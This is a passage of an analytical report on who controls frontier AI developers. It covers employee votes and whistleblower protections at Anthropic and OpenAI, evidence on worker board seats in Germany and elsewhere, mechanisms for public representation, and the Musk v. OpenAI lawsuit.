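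Sources describe only briefly what employees can vote on. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) refers to "specified protections". A month before the public filing, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) reported a plan to use the employees' stock for tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. This would fit the employee vote that can help settle a dispute over Anthropic's seventh director, who can cast the deciding vote when the board is split. These descriptions don't include an employee vote on training runs or releases.

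The employees' votes could also weaken the Long-Term Benefit Trust, because founders and employees together can overrule it, according to thezvi. Employees could protect the trust by refusing to support the founders, but this might achieve nothing if the founders can overrule it without them.

Public descriptions of the stock do not make clear which of these is true, what majority a Class E vote needs, whether employees can block any change on their own, or whether people who leave the company keep their votes. If they lose their votes, an employee who resigns in protest gives up her say, and a manager who dismisses a critic also removes a voter. If they keep them, people who no longer see the company's test results could help decide.

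A separate vote for employees appears to be new. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* quotes what are probably the rules for changing the trust before the listing. One route required consent from founders, holders of half the Series A preferred stock, and holders of 75% of the voting power of the other voting preferred stock. The other required 85% of all voting power. Employees who owned voting shares counted towards the 85%, but neither route gave employees a separate vote.

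Class E ends when the founders' Class F share does, so employees would lose their votes about eighteen months after the number of founders fell too low. Class E breaks ties between founders and trustees, so it is less needed once the founders have gone. But employees might want a vote most when new managers with no history at the company take over.

### Letters, resignations and unions

Employees also have power that doesn't come from a company's charter. Popular AI describes how Anthropic's board supervises management while executives and staff decide how to build, train and deploy Claude. If enough of those staff refuse to do this work or leave, it stops. In 2023, OpenAI's employees brought back Sam Altman by threatening to leave.

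In 2018, more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. In response, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. But employees had no formal say over whether Google kept the promise, and the company dropped it in February 2025.

About 200 Google DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of the staff, signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that about 300 of the lab's London staff were trying to join the Communication Workers Union. They objected to Google dropping its promise not to use AI for weapons and to its work for the Israeli government.

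A union can keep pressing a demand after the people who first made it have left. In Britain, a union with enough support can also force an employer to recognise it. The employer then has to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but it can refuse to discuss a weapons contract or a model's release date. British law protects strikes mainly when they concern jobs and working conditions, so a strike over who may use a model could expose the union to a lawsuit. The organising drive gave DeepMind's staff more influence with Google, but it did not let them veto the contracts they opposed.

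The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", from July 2026, raised the question of how fast companies should develop AI. Dario Amodei used almost the same words in the title of his September essay calling for the industry to slow down. The letter may have made it easier for a chief executive to take that position, but the similar wording doesn't prove it. Anthropic's own commitment was narrower. According to thezvi's reading of its prospectus, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but thinks any further measures have to apply to the whole industry. An open letter gives its signatories no way to hold a company to either position.

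An employee who resigns after seeing a problem from inside can reveal more about it than a letter can. Two leaders of OpenAI's safety work quit in May 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", Time reported. Altman acknowledged the criticism and said OpenAI had more to do. Later that month, the company formed a safety committee, which at first included Altman and later became the committee that Zico Kolter chairs. Leike's criticism may have led OpenAI to form the committee sooner, but the company lost one of its best-informed critics when he moved to Anthropic.

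### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign, although he believed he was giving up stock worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

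After the report, Altman apologised for the clause and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company removed the threat from its exit papers, let Kokotajlo keep his stock, and released former employees from the promise, except where OpenAI had made the same promise in return.

The dispute led to wider demands. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies to promise not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.

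California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks. Large developers must give the relevant staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

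These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who overhears that Marlow has skipped its tests would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The act protects reports to officials but not to newspapers. A report does not delay the release, so the model may be on sale by the time the attorney general has read the report, investigated and perhaps gone to court.

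A disclosure right also helps only if somebody recognises the danger. At OpenAI in June 2026, a safe way to report to the attorney general would have made little difference unless someone had strongly disagreed with the advice to carry on testing.

### What a delay costs an employee

Safety staff may understand a model's risks much better than investors do, yet share their financial interest in releasing it. Staff holdings at Anthropic are estimated at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million for each of its 5,300 employees. Early employees own far more than recent ones, so the typical holding is probably much smaller, but it may still be most of an employee's wealth.

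Suppose an engineer at Marlow owns $5 million of its stock. The company is considering two more months of testing, which she expects to cut the share price by 10%, costing her $500,000. If the testing also reduced the chance of an accident that would make her shares worthless, from 1% to 0.1%, that would be worth 0.9% of $5 million, or $45,000, to her. She would still be about $455,000 worse off. To break even, she would need the testing to cut the chance of such an accident by ten percentage points.

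An employee loses nothing if the share price recovers before she sells, so it matters when she is allowed to sell. In May 2025, while Anthropic was private, it offered to buy shares from people who had worked there for at least two years. They could sell up to 20% of their holdings, up to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Participants therefore kept at least 80% of their stock, and the company's value then rose about 24-fold before the listing.

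Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*). Most holders otherwise had to wait up to 180 days, though they could sell some shares earlier, in the weeks after the offering and around earnings reports (Legal 500, 2026, *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7*). An employee who plans to sell shares to buy a house when the next window opens has a strong reason to oppose a training delay the week before. When Amodei announced the training delay in November, staff probably still could not sell much of their stock. The price rose, so the announcement did not test whether they would accept a loss.

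Letting staff sell more of their shares would reduce the conflict of interest. If Marlow's engineer sold $4 million of her stock and invested the money elsewhere, the same 10% fall would cost her $100,000. If she pledged that $4 million of stock to charity instead, she would still lose only $100,000 herself, but the charities would lose $400,000, and she might care about their loss almost as much as her own. Linking Class E votes to pledges therefore weakens the conflict without removing it.

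Voting against one's financial interest also costs much less than resigning over it. Suppose Marlow's staff hold a secret ballot on the delay, and the engineer has a one in 1,000 chance of casting the deciding vote. Voting for the delay then costs her an expected $500, because her vote will almost certainly not change the result. If she resigned, she would lose $500,000 of unvested stock for certain. But the small chance of casting the deciding vote also gives each voter little reason to spend a weekend reading the test results.

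There is good evidence that some employees will accept large financial losses. Kokotajlo's refusal is an especially clear example because he expected to lose most of his family's wealth and had no assurance that OpenAI would relent. The Google employees who resigned over Project Maven gave up well-paid jobs. Leike's case is weaker evidence of financial sacrifice, since he soon joined another leading AI company. Employees who pledge shares to charity also give up money, but they may still want their wealth to grow.

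These examples of individuals do not show how a majority would vote. Most of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter, but signing was also in their financial interest. A veto that needs a majority of staff depends on what the typical employee will do when a delay is expensive, whereas a right to warn can work even if only one person is willing to use it.

### Employee directors and safety vetoes

Employees could have a permanent place on an AI company's board. Under Delaware law, Anthropic could give Class E a board seat, much as it gave Class T four seats. An employee director would see the board's papers and could question managers about a risk before they set a release date.

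Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, a 2018 bill that Congress did not pass, went further. It would have required American companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue to let employees elect at least 40% of their directors, a share closer to what German law gives workers at large companies. At Anthropic, that would mean three of seven seats. The trust already has the right to fill the other four, so shareholders, including the founders, would elect no directors unless the trust gave up seats or the board grew.

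One objection to employee votes is that managers choose the voters by hiring them. Anthropic had just over 800 employees in May 2025 and about 5,300 by the time it filed its prospectus, so roughly 85% of its staff had joined in less than a year and a half. If each employee had one vote, these recent hires would easily control an election. Weighting votes by pledged shares avoids this problem but gives the most power to the richest early employees.

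A company could also give small holders more influence by making each person's votes equal to the square root of their shares. Someone with 10,000 shares would then cast 100 votes, and someone with 100 shares would cast ten. But a large investor could divide 10,000 shares among 100 accounts and cast 1,000 votes, so the company would have to find out who really owned each account.

An employee director would owe the company confidentiality, so she often could not tell the employees who elected her what the tests had found. The chief executive she was supposed to supervise might control her pay and promotion. A guaranteed job for several years after her term would help her act independently, as would a fixed bonus that did not depend on the share price.

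If the whole staff held a veto, employees could threaten to block a safe model until they got a pay rise, and investors who feared this might demand higher returns. Most employees would also have no special knowledge of the risk. Blair and Stout's argument against letting any single group control the board also applies to such a veto.

A narrower veto could avoid some of this. Marlow's charter might let the twenty people who run its safety tests delay a release for sixty days if twelve of them state in writing that the company has not finished a test it promised. Others could check that claim, and the testers could not use the veto in disputes over pay. The trustees could extend the delay or end it early. Marlow's managers could still defeat the veto by moving cautious testers to other work just before a launch, so the charter would also have to fix the list of eligible voters on the day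 testing begins.

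## Worker seats on company boards: the evidence from Germany and elsewhere

Anthropic's employees have only just received their votes, so nobody knows how they will use them. Germany has required some companies to let workers elect part of the board since 1951, so economists have had time to measure the results of this right, called codetermination. Nearly all the research concerns pay, jobs, investment and profits, because workers wanted the seats mainly to protect their livelihoods.

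### Two boards and a casting vote

A large German company has two boards. The executive board runs the business day to day. The supervisory board appoints the executives, sets their pay, can dismiss them, and approves major decisions such as large investments. Workers elect some members of the supervisory board but none of the executive board. The table gives the rules as described in *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020).

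| Company | Workers' share of the supervisory board | Who prevails in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 employees | None, except one-third at most stock corporations founded before 10 August 1994 | Shareholders, who have a majority |
| 501 to 2,000 employees | One-third | Shareholders, who have a majority |
| More than 2,000 employees | One-half | The chair, who can break a tie |
| Coal, iron and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees | One-half | A neutral extra member |

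The 1976 law gives workers half the supervisory board seats at large companies, but shareholders still have the final say. Suppose a 20-seat board votes on closing a factory, with the ten shareholder representatives in favor and the ten worker representatives against. The board votes again, and if it ties again, the chair can cast an extra vote, so the shareholders win 11 to 10. The shareholder side in practice chooses the chair, because its representatives make the choice if no candidate gets two-thirds of the board's votes.

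The workers' side may not even reach a tie. At least one of its seats goes to a representative of the company's senior managers, and others go to union officials from outside the company. Gorton and Schmid (2000) point out in *Class Struggle inside the Firm* that these groups and the ordinary employees can influence a decision only if they all agree. If the managers' representative votes to close the factory, the shareholders win 11 to 9 without using the casting vote.

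Supervisory boards reportedly make many decisions unanimously. A unanimous vote doesn't show whether the workers' side won concessions beforehand or gave in because it expected to lose.

Many worker representatives also sit on a works council, a separate body that employees can elect at any site with at least five staff. The council has a say over working hours, staff monitoring and dismissals. A German worker representative who is outvoted on the supervisory board may therefore still be able to bargain through the works council.

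### Half the seats and the company's value

Early studies of the effects of codetermination used few companies and reached conflicting results. FitzRoy and Kraft studied 68 companies before and after the 1976 law and concluded that it had cut productivity by 19.7%. Gurdon and Rai studied 28 companies and found a higher return on assets after the law.

Gorton and Schmid used a much larger sample, with 902 annual observations from 1989 to 1993 drawn from the 250 largest listed German companies outside finance. They measured the ratio of each company's market value to its value in the accounts. After allowing for size, industry and ownership, they found that this ratio was 26% lower where workers held half the board seats than where they held a third. In the published version, *Capital, Labor, and The Firm* (2004), they put the discount at 31%.

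They also found that companies with equal representation had more employees and more debt. Worker representatives may have protected jobs that shareholders would have cut. Shareholders may have responded by having the company borrow more, since money owed to lenders is not available to workers.

Companies get equal representation because they are large, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of size. Gorton and Schmid adjusted for size in several ways, but the discount may partly reflect other differences between large and smaller employers that investors dislike.

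A discount of 31% would also give companies a strong reason to stay below the threshold. Suppose a company has 2,010 employees and is worth €1 billion. If the whole discount began at the threshold, cutting ten jobs would raise the company's value by about €450 million. But Jäger and Schoefer (2026) report in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* that companies do not seem to cluster just below the thresholds for worker seats. Some German owners may instead avoid the law by running their businesses as partnerships, which Gorton and Schmid note are much more common in Germany than in Britain or the United States.

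### The 1994 reform

A political compromise in Germany later allowed a better comparison. Until 1994, most stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, however few people they employed. The government wanted to end this rule for all corporations with up to 500 employees, but the opposition wanted to keep it. They agreed to end it only for those founded on or after 10 August 1994, so two similar companies founded a few months apart could have different boards permanently.

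Jäger and colleagues compared 229 stock corporations founded within two years of that date. They also used 12,639 limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed, to check whether companies founded in those years differed for some other reason. Few founders could have timed the founding of their company to avoid the rule, because politicians reached the compromise only weeks before it became law.

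Worker seats had no clear effect on pay. Depending on the method, companies with them paid between 0.4% and 2.3% more than those without, after allowing for differences between their workers. These gaps could be due to chance, and the main comparison rules out a gain of more than 4%. American unions, by contrast, are typically associated with 10% to 20% higher pay.

The study also tested a prominent argument against worker seats. In 1979, the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that workers with control rights would start "eating it up" by turning the company's assets into income for themselves. For example, a company might be able to buy a €10 million machine that will bring in €12 million and has no resale value. If workers can later claim a quarter of the €12 million, the owners will get back only €9 million. Owners who expect this won't buy the machine, and both sides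 will be worse off.

Jäger and colleagues found no sign that worker seats reduce investment. Companies with worker seats had an estimated 55% to 80% more buildings, equipment and other fixed assets per worker than companies without them. The margins of error are so wide that the true difference could be close to zero, but a large fall in investment is unlikely. About half the companies in each group were still in business after 20 years.

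These were mostly small companies that had never sold shares to the public. Among those without worker seats, the typical company had about 50 full-time workers, and fewer than 7% had reached 500 employees. An AI developer that needs billions of dollars from investors every year is in a very different position.

### Norway, Finland and France

Simple comparisons of Norwegian companies with and without worker directors can easily mislead. *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) followed about 1.5 million workers at 128,000 companies from 2004 to 2014. People who moved to a company with worker directors gained about 4% in pay compared with former colleagues who moved to another company without them. When a company's value added (revenue minus the cost of inputs) fell by 10%, wages also fell less at companies with worker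 directors (0.2%) than at companies without them (0.9%).

Companies with worker directors also tend to be larger and more unionised, and the advantages in those figures disappeared once Blandhol and colleagues accounted for size and union membership. They also compared Norwegian companies just above and just below the number of employees at which workers gain the right to board seats. Those just above it were much more likely to have worker directors, but they paid their workers no more.

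Finland's milder 1991 law gave workers at companies with at least 150 employees a right to be heard by management and let the two sides negotiate the details. Most companies and their workers agreed on an advisory council. If they could not agree, workers could take 20% of the seats on whichever board or management group the company chose, but their representatives had no say over hiring or dismissing managers or over pay negotiations.

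*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared companies above and below the Finnish law's 150-employee threshold, before and after it took effect. At the companies it covered, output per worker rose by about 7%, and the number of people who lost their jobs and became unemployed or left the workforce fell by about 14%. The law took effect during a deep recession, so the effect on job losses may be smaller in normal times. Worker representatives told the researchers that their role was to improve communication and that they had no direct power over decisions. Managers may have found other ways to save money after representatives explained what layoffs would do, or workers may have accepted changes more readily once they knew the reasons.

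France, where unions and managers are much more hostile to each other, introduced worker directors at large companies in 2015. According to Jäger and Schoefer, a 2025 study by Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke found results there similar to those in Germany and Finland.

### Why the studies disagree

The German studies reach different results partly because they examine different changes. Gorton and Schmid measured the effect of raising workers' share of board seats from a third to half at some of Germany's largest listed companies. Jäger and colleagues studied much smaller companies, comparing those where workers had a third of the seats with those where they had none. Giving workers a third of the seats could leave investors unharmed even if giving workers half would lose investors money.

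The studies also measured different outcomes. A share price can fall because investors expect a company to keep staff it doesn't need, even if nobody's pay rises. Gorton and Schmid's sample included the years around German reunification, when companies could move work to cheaper labour in the east and worker representatives had good reason to resist. But the Norwegian results suggest that much of the gap between early and later findings comes from the kind of company that has worker representation. The 31% discount is therefore weak evidence of how much the seats themselves lower a company's share price.

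*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) reviews research from several countries and finds effects that are zero or small and positive. It also examines ten major reforms in European countries since the 1960s and finds no significant change in wage growth, productivity or economic growth, although estimates for whole countries are imprecise. One explanation it offers is that the laws give workers little authority, since shareholders can nearly always outvote them. Another is that many European employers already listened to their staff, so formal seats added little. Unions and labour law may also have already dealt with many of the same problems.

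The small effects of worker seats weaken the arguments both for and against them. If Marlow gave employees a third of its board seats, investors would have little reason to expect the change to ruin the company. But Marlow's staff probably couldn't stop a release, because shareholders would still elect the other two-thirds of the board.

### Volkswagen

Workers at the carmaker Volkswagen have far more power than codetermination law alone would give them. They hold ten of the 20 seats on its supervisory board, as at other German companies of its size. But two of the other ten members represent Lower Saxony, the state where Volkswagen has its headquarters and most of its German plants, and the state's politicians depend on the votes of Volkswagen's workers. If the state's two members vote with the workers' ten, they win 12 to 8, and the chair cannot use the tie-breaking vote.

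The Volkswagen Act, a 1960 federal law written for this one company, adds further protection. Major shareholder resolutions need more than 80% of the vote, so Lower Saxony can block them with its 20%. Two-thirds of the supervisory board, or 14 members, must approve building or relocating a plant. Even if all ten shareholder representatives want to move a plant, they need four worker representatives to agree. The Porsche and Piëch families therefore cannot force such a move, even though they control just over half of Volkswagen's votes.

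None of this prevented the diesel emissions fraud. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as American rules allowed. American regulators exposed the fraud in September 2015, when about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The fraud has cost the company more than €30 billion.

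Gorton and Schmid note that a supervisory board gets much of its information from the executive board. A secret kept by engineers and managers was therefore unlikely to reach it. Worker representatives who did learn of the software would have had mixed motives. Diesel engines that met emissions limits without cheating would have been more expensive or less attractive to drivers, which threatened jobs, while the pollution mostly harmed people who did not work for Volkswagen. Lower Saxony's representatives were supposed to consider the wider public, and they did not stop the fraud either.

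Worker representation affected who bore the losses after Volkswagen's emissions scandal. In November 2016, the company and its works council agreed to cut 30,000 jobs without compulsory layoffs.

Managers can corrupt a powerful employee representative, as happened at Volkswagen. Klaus Volkert, who led the works council and sat on the supervisory board, secretly received nearly €2 million in special bonuses from the company. A German court sentenced him to prison in 2008.

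A dispute in 2024 tested the workers' power over the issue they cared about most, job security. In September, Volkswagen cancelled an agreement that had ruled out compulsory layoffs since 1994, and said it might have to close plants in Germany for the first time. In October, the head of the works council, Daniela Cavallo, said managers planned to close at least three. Lower Saxony's premier, who sat on the supervisory board, opposed closures. In December, about 100,000 workers joined short strikes.

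On 20 December, Volkswagen and the union IG Metall reached a deal. The company dropped its plans for immediate closures and ruled out compulsory layoffs until the end of 2030. The union accepted more than 35,000 job cuts by 2030 through retirement and voluntary departures. Workers also gave up pay rises and some bonuses, and car production in Dresden was to end in 2025.

It is hard to say how much the board seats contributed. Managers knew they would struggle to get closures through the supervisory board, but the strikes also made a long dispute expensive. Volkswagen could cancel the old job guarantee by giving notice, much as an AI company can cancel its safety policy. But unlike the people a safety policy protects, Volkswagen's workers had enough power to make the company negotiate a new guarantee.

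### Proposals for American companies

American senators have proposed worker seats several times, and polls cited by Blandhol and colleagues suggest that most voters like the idea. The Reward Work Act would let employees elect a third of the directors at larger companies, and Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act would let them elect 40%. On a 15-seat board, that would be five directors under the first bill and six under the second, so the other directors could outvote them without a casting vote.

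American and Norwegian companies both have a single board, so Norway's system is a closer comparison than Germany's. Worker directors in Norway are probably more involved in running the business than those in Germany, but Blandhol and colleagues found that they had little effect on pay or company performance.

The results might be different in the United States, where only about 6% of private-sector workers have a collective agreement and most have nothing like a works council. Board seats could matter more to employees who have no other formal voice. But employee directors would also have less of the support from outside the boardroom that Volkswagen's workers relied on heavily in 2024. Jäger and Schoefer urge caution about applying the European estimates to the United States.

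### From protecting jobs to protecting other people

Board seats generally give German employees no claim on profits, so a worker representative who blocks a profitable but risky project may protect her job and lose little. An employee director at Marlow who owned its shares might have interests closer to those of the investors.

Worker seats may still make a company more careful about its survival. Gorton and Schmid describe a study of 64 companies by Benelli, Loderer and Lys, who found that share returns became steadier after Germany strengthened codetermination. They thought companies might be making less risky investments. That would make sense, because employees can lose their jobs if a gamble fails but may gain little if it succeeds.

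That caution would cover only part of the danger from an AI model. Employees who want to keep their jobs have reason to worry about the $10 billion an accident would cost Marlow in the earlier example. Their jobs give them no similar reason to worry about the $490 billion it would cost outsiders, although many may care about it anyway.

Evidence from Finland offers some hope that employees could help a board notice danger sooner. If better communication can make a factory more productive, it may also help an engineer's warning reach directors before a release. But Harju and colleagues found that the Finnish law had no effect on how often workers were off sick, even though illness harms workers themselves. Sick leave is only a rough measure of safety at work, and the law gave representatives no power to insist on changes.

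An AI company could borrow Volkswagen's special majority to give employees more power over a specific safety decision. Suppose its board has nine directors, three elected by staff and one appointed by a public body, and its charter requires six votes to release a model before outside testers have finished. The other five directors could approve an early release only if at least one of those four voted with them.

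The rule would make early releases harder, but it would also let employee directors trade their votes. Managers could offer staff a five-year job guarantee in return for one director's vote to release an untested model. Staff would have safer jobs, but the public would bear the risk of the release.

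## Power for communities and the public

If employee directors trade a safety vote for job security, people outside the company have nobody on the board to object. Marlow's model could harm a patient whose hospital uses it, or a city on another continent where few people have heard of Marlow. Neither the patient nor the city's residents can vote for Marlow's directors. Somebody would have to act for them, and much depends on who can appoint and remove that person.

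### Who could act for the public

| Representative | Who chooses them | What they can block | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Voters, in California and Delaware | Nothing alone, but a court can stop a breach at their request | Voters, at the next election |
| Trustees, as at Anthropic | The sitting trustees | Nothing directly; they elect directors who can vote against a decision | Fellow trustees, when a one-year term ends |
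| Elected citizens | Users, residents or another electorate | Whatever the charter lists | The same electorate |
| Citizens drawn by lot | Chance, with adjustments so that the group resembles the population | Usually nothing, though a charter could give them a veto | Usually nobody, since they serve short fixed terms |
| Civil society directors | Charities, unions or other groups that the charter names | Nothing alone; each has one vote on the board | The group that nominated them |
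| Government with a golden share | Voters, indirectly | The decisions that the share covers | Voters, indirectly |

State officials and trustees already have these roles at OpenAI and Anthropic. No leading American AI developer is known to have adopted any of the other four.

Elections may draw few voters, even though they sound like the most democratic option. From 2009, Facebook let users vote on policy changes, but the result was binding only if 30% of users voted. In December 2012, users voted on a set of changes that included abolishing these votes. About 668,000 people took part, and most opposed the changes, but a binding result required roughly 300 million voters. Facebook went ahead with the changes.

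Citizens chosen by lot don't have to campaign or seek re-election. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had 99 such members, and its recommendation on abortion led to the 2018 referendum that changed the constitution. But the assembly could not change the law itself, because parliament had to call the referendum and voters had to approve the change. A panel at Marlow would depend on the board in the same way unless the charter made the panel's decisions binding.

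Charities and unions can bring expertise and stay involved for years. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, gives environmental groups, social groups and businesses each a third of the votes in its general assembly. Seats for charities at Marlow would give the public little power if the board could decide which charities to invite. A charity that relied on Marlow for grants might also hesitate to vote against it.

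A golden share lets its holder veto certain decisions, even if the holder owns very little of the company. The American government received one in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel. It covers decisions such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or sending jobs abroad. Three months later, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, but reversed the decision after the commerce secretary reportedly warned that the administration would use its share. Lower Saxony's stake in Volkswagen similarly helps to protect the company's German plants.

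Both governments were protecting jobs, which wins votes. But a government that wanted AI for weapons or surveillance might see Marlow's safety limits as an obstacle. It could not use its golden share to force a release, but it could threaten to veto a merger unless Marlow dropped a limit on military use.

### A golden share held for citizens

Open-sourcing a model is one way to spread control over AI, because anyone can then download and change it. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) warn that this may be too dangerous for some highly capable models, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the model. They recommend considering alternatives, including democratic oversight of developers' decisions. One proposal is a golden share held by a purpose trust with a citizen committee.

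Marlow could set this up by issuing one share with no claim on its profits. The charter would forbid an early release, or any change to that rule, without the consent of that share's holder. A trust would hold the share and vote as directed by a committee of 25 citizens. A lottery would choose them for two-year terms, and independent staff would explain the test results to them. Marlow would fund the committee two years in advance, so the company could not cut the committee's budget after an unwelcome vote. If investors demanded an early release and 14 citizens voted against it, the release would have to wait.

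Much of this has legal precedent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds this kind of share, but it can only elect directors, whereas Marlow's citizens could refuse the release themselves.

The citizens would depend heavily on the staff who briefed them. They would also suffer little of the harm from a veto. If the model could help doctors find cancers earlier, delaying it would harm patients, and the committee might hear less from them than from safety experts. Marlow could limit this harm by making each veto expire after 90 days unless the citizens renewed it. The charter or trust deed would also have to give somebody outside the company a right to sue if the trustees ignored the citizens' vote.

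### What communities have received so far

In April 2025, while it was still planning its restructuring, OpenAI set up a commission to advise on the future of its nonprofit. OpenAI chose the members, who included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta. After hearing from hundreds of people at nonprofits and community groups, the commission reported in July that AI was too important for a corporation alone to govern. It made non-binding recommendations that the nonprofit stay in control, start funding communities quickly, and give people affected by AI a say in its development.

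The commission got some of what it asked for. The nonprofit kept control, but OpenAI had announced that in May, two months before the report. The day after the report, OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community organisations, and by December it had awarded about $40 million of this to 208 groups. The commission also recommended giving people a say, but this has not led to a community seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

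At the conversion, OpenAI also announced a much larger commitment of $25 billion for health and for technical work to make society resilient to AI. Not For Private Gain called the plans laudable if carried out well, but noted that OpenAI had not said when it would spend the money. The $25 billion is about a fifth of the Foundation's stake at the time, and the $50 million is less than 0.05%. Community groups can apply for grants but have no legal power to object to a release.

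Anthropic put 846.8 million non-voting Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund, according to Lichtenberg. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83. The shares would carry ordinary votes only after the fund sold them to an outside buyer.

Communities with a real claim on the fund's money could do a lot of good with it. But a 10% fall in the share price would reduce the fund's value by about $7 billion, so those communities would have a financial reason to side with investors against a costly delay.

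AI developers have also asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a small model on the results. The model showed less bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's own rules, and did about as well at language and mathematics. Anthropic later took a principle about disability rights from this exercise and added it to the rules for Claude 3. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries, then adopted some changes to its own rules and declined others.

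These trials changed what some models would say, but the participants could not decide when a company released a model, how much it spent on security or whether it stopped a dangerous test. They also could not make a company use the rules they had voted for.

### Who can enforce a charitable promise

A charity usually serves a large and changing group of people. If any of them could sue whenever they disliked a decision, the charity might spend its donations on lawyers. The law therefore generally leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general, who acts for the public.

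Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The state's supreme court then ruled that people with a "special interest" in a trust, such as its trustees, could also sue, partly because it was impractical to rely on the attorney general alone. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, describes a later case, from 2005. A donor had funded a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, on the condition that the money would go to another medical school if UCLA did not meet the terms. The court let the donor sue when UCLA failed to appoint a qualified person.

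Donors, trustees and a few others may be able to enforce a charity's promises. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, so an ordinary person would struggle to show a special interest beyond the one everyone shares.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He sued in federal court in August 2024, claiming that his gifts had created a charitable trust. He said he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source.

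In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers indicated that the case depended on whether this trust existed. If it did, she was inclined to keep the business under the nonprofit's control, and if it did not, Musk had no right to challenge the plan, Fortune (2025) reported. She declined to block the conversion in the meantime because she thought the question "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she offered an early trial because of the public interest at stake, another Fortune (2025) article reported.

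OpenAI then argued that Musk could not sue because he had given the money through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds. Donors to these funds give up legal ownership of their money, but their advice on where to send it is usually followed. The judge rejected this argument in January 2026 because the intermediaries had passed on the money as Musk advised, and because she thought ruling otherwise would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce. She left the question of whether Musk had attached terms to his gifts for the trial. A gift can create a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is for a charity's general purposes.

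FindLaw also reports evidence that is awkward for OpenAI. In November 2017, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in private notes that converting to a for-profit company without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". After setting up its commercial subsidiary in 2019, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there. Sam Altman told Musk that investors "should never expect a profit", although the total cap on their returns was above $250 billion.

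Musk was an imperfect champion of the public interest. He had earlier suggested that OpenAI attach itself to his carmaker, Tesla, and by the time he sued he owned a rival AI company. He dropped his fraud claims before the trial, leaving breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense). He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and make OpenAI purely a nonprofit again. According to Particle.news' *Musk v. OpenAI Heads to Trial After Judge Narrows Case*, he also sought up to $134 billion, which he said would go to OpenAI's nonprofit. Deseret News (2026) put the sum at $150 billion, from defendants who included Microsoft.

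On 18 May 2026, the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. It deliberated for two hours, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI had argued that Musk suspected its intentions in 2017 and received a draft announcement of the new subsidiary in 2019. Musk said he did not discover the full extent of the change until 2023. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and said there was so much evidence for it that she had been ready to dismiss the claims "on the spot", Fortune (2026) reported.

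Because of this finding, the jurors did not have to decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, as the verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows. The court awarded Musk nothing and did not change OpenAI's structure. His lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal that the evidence on the trust was strong and that he planned to appeal.

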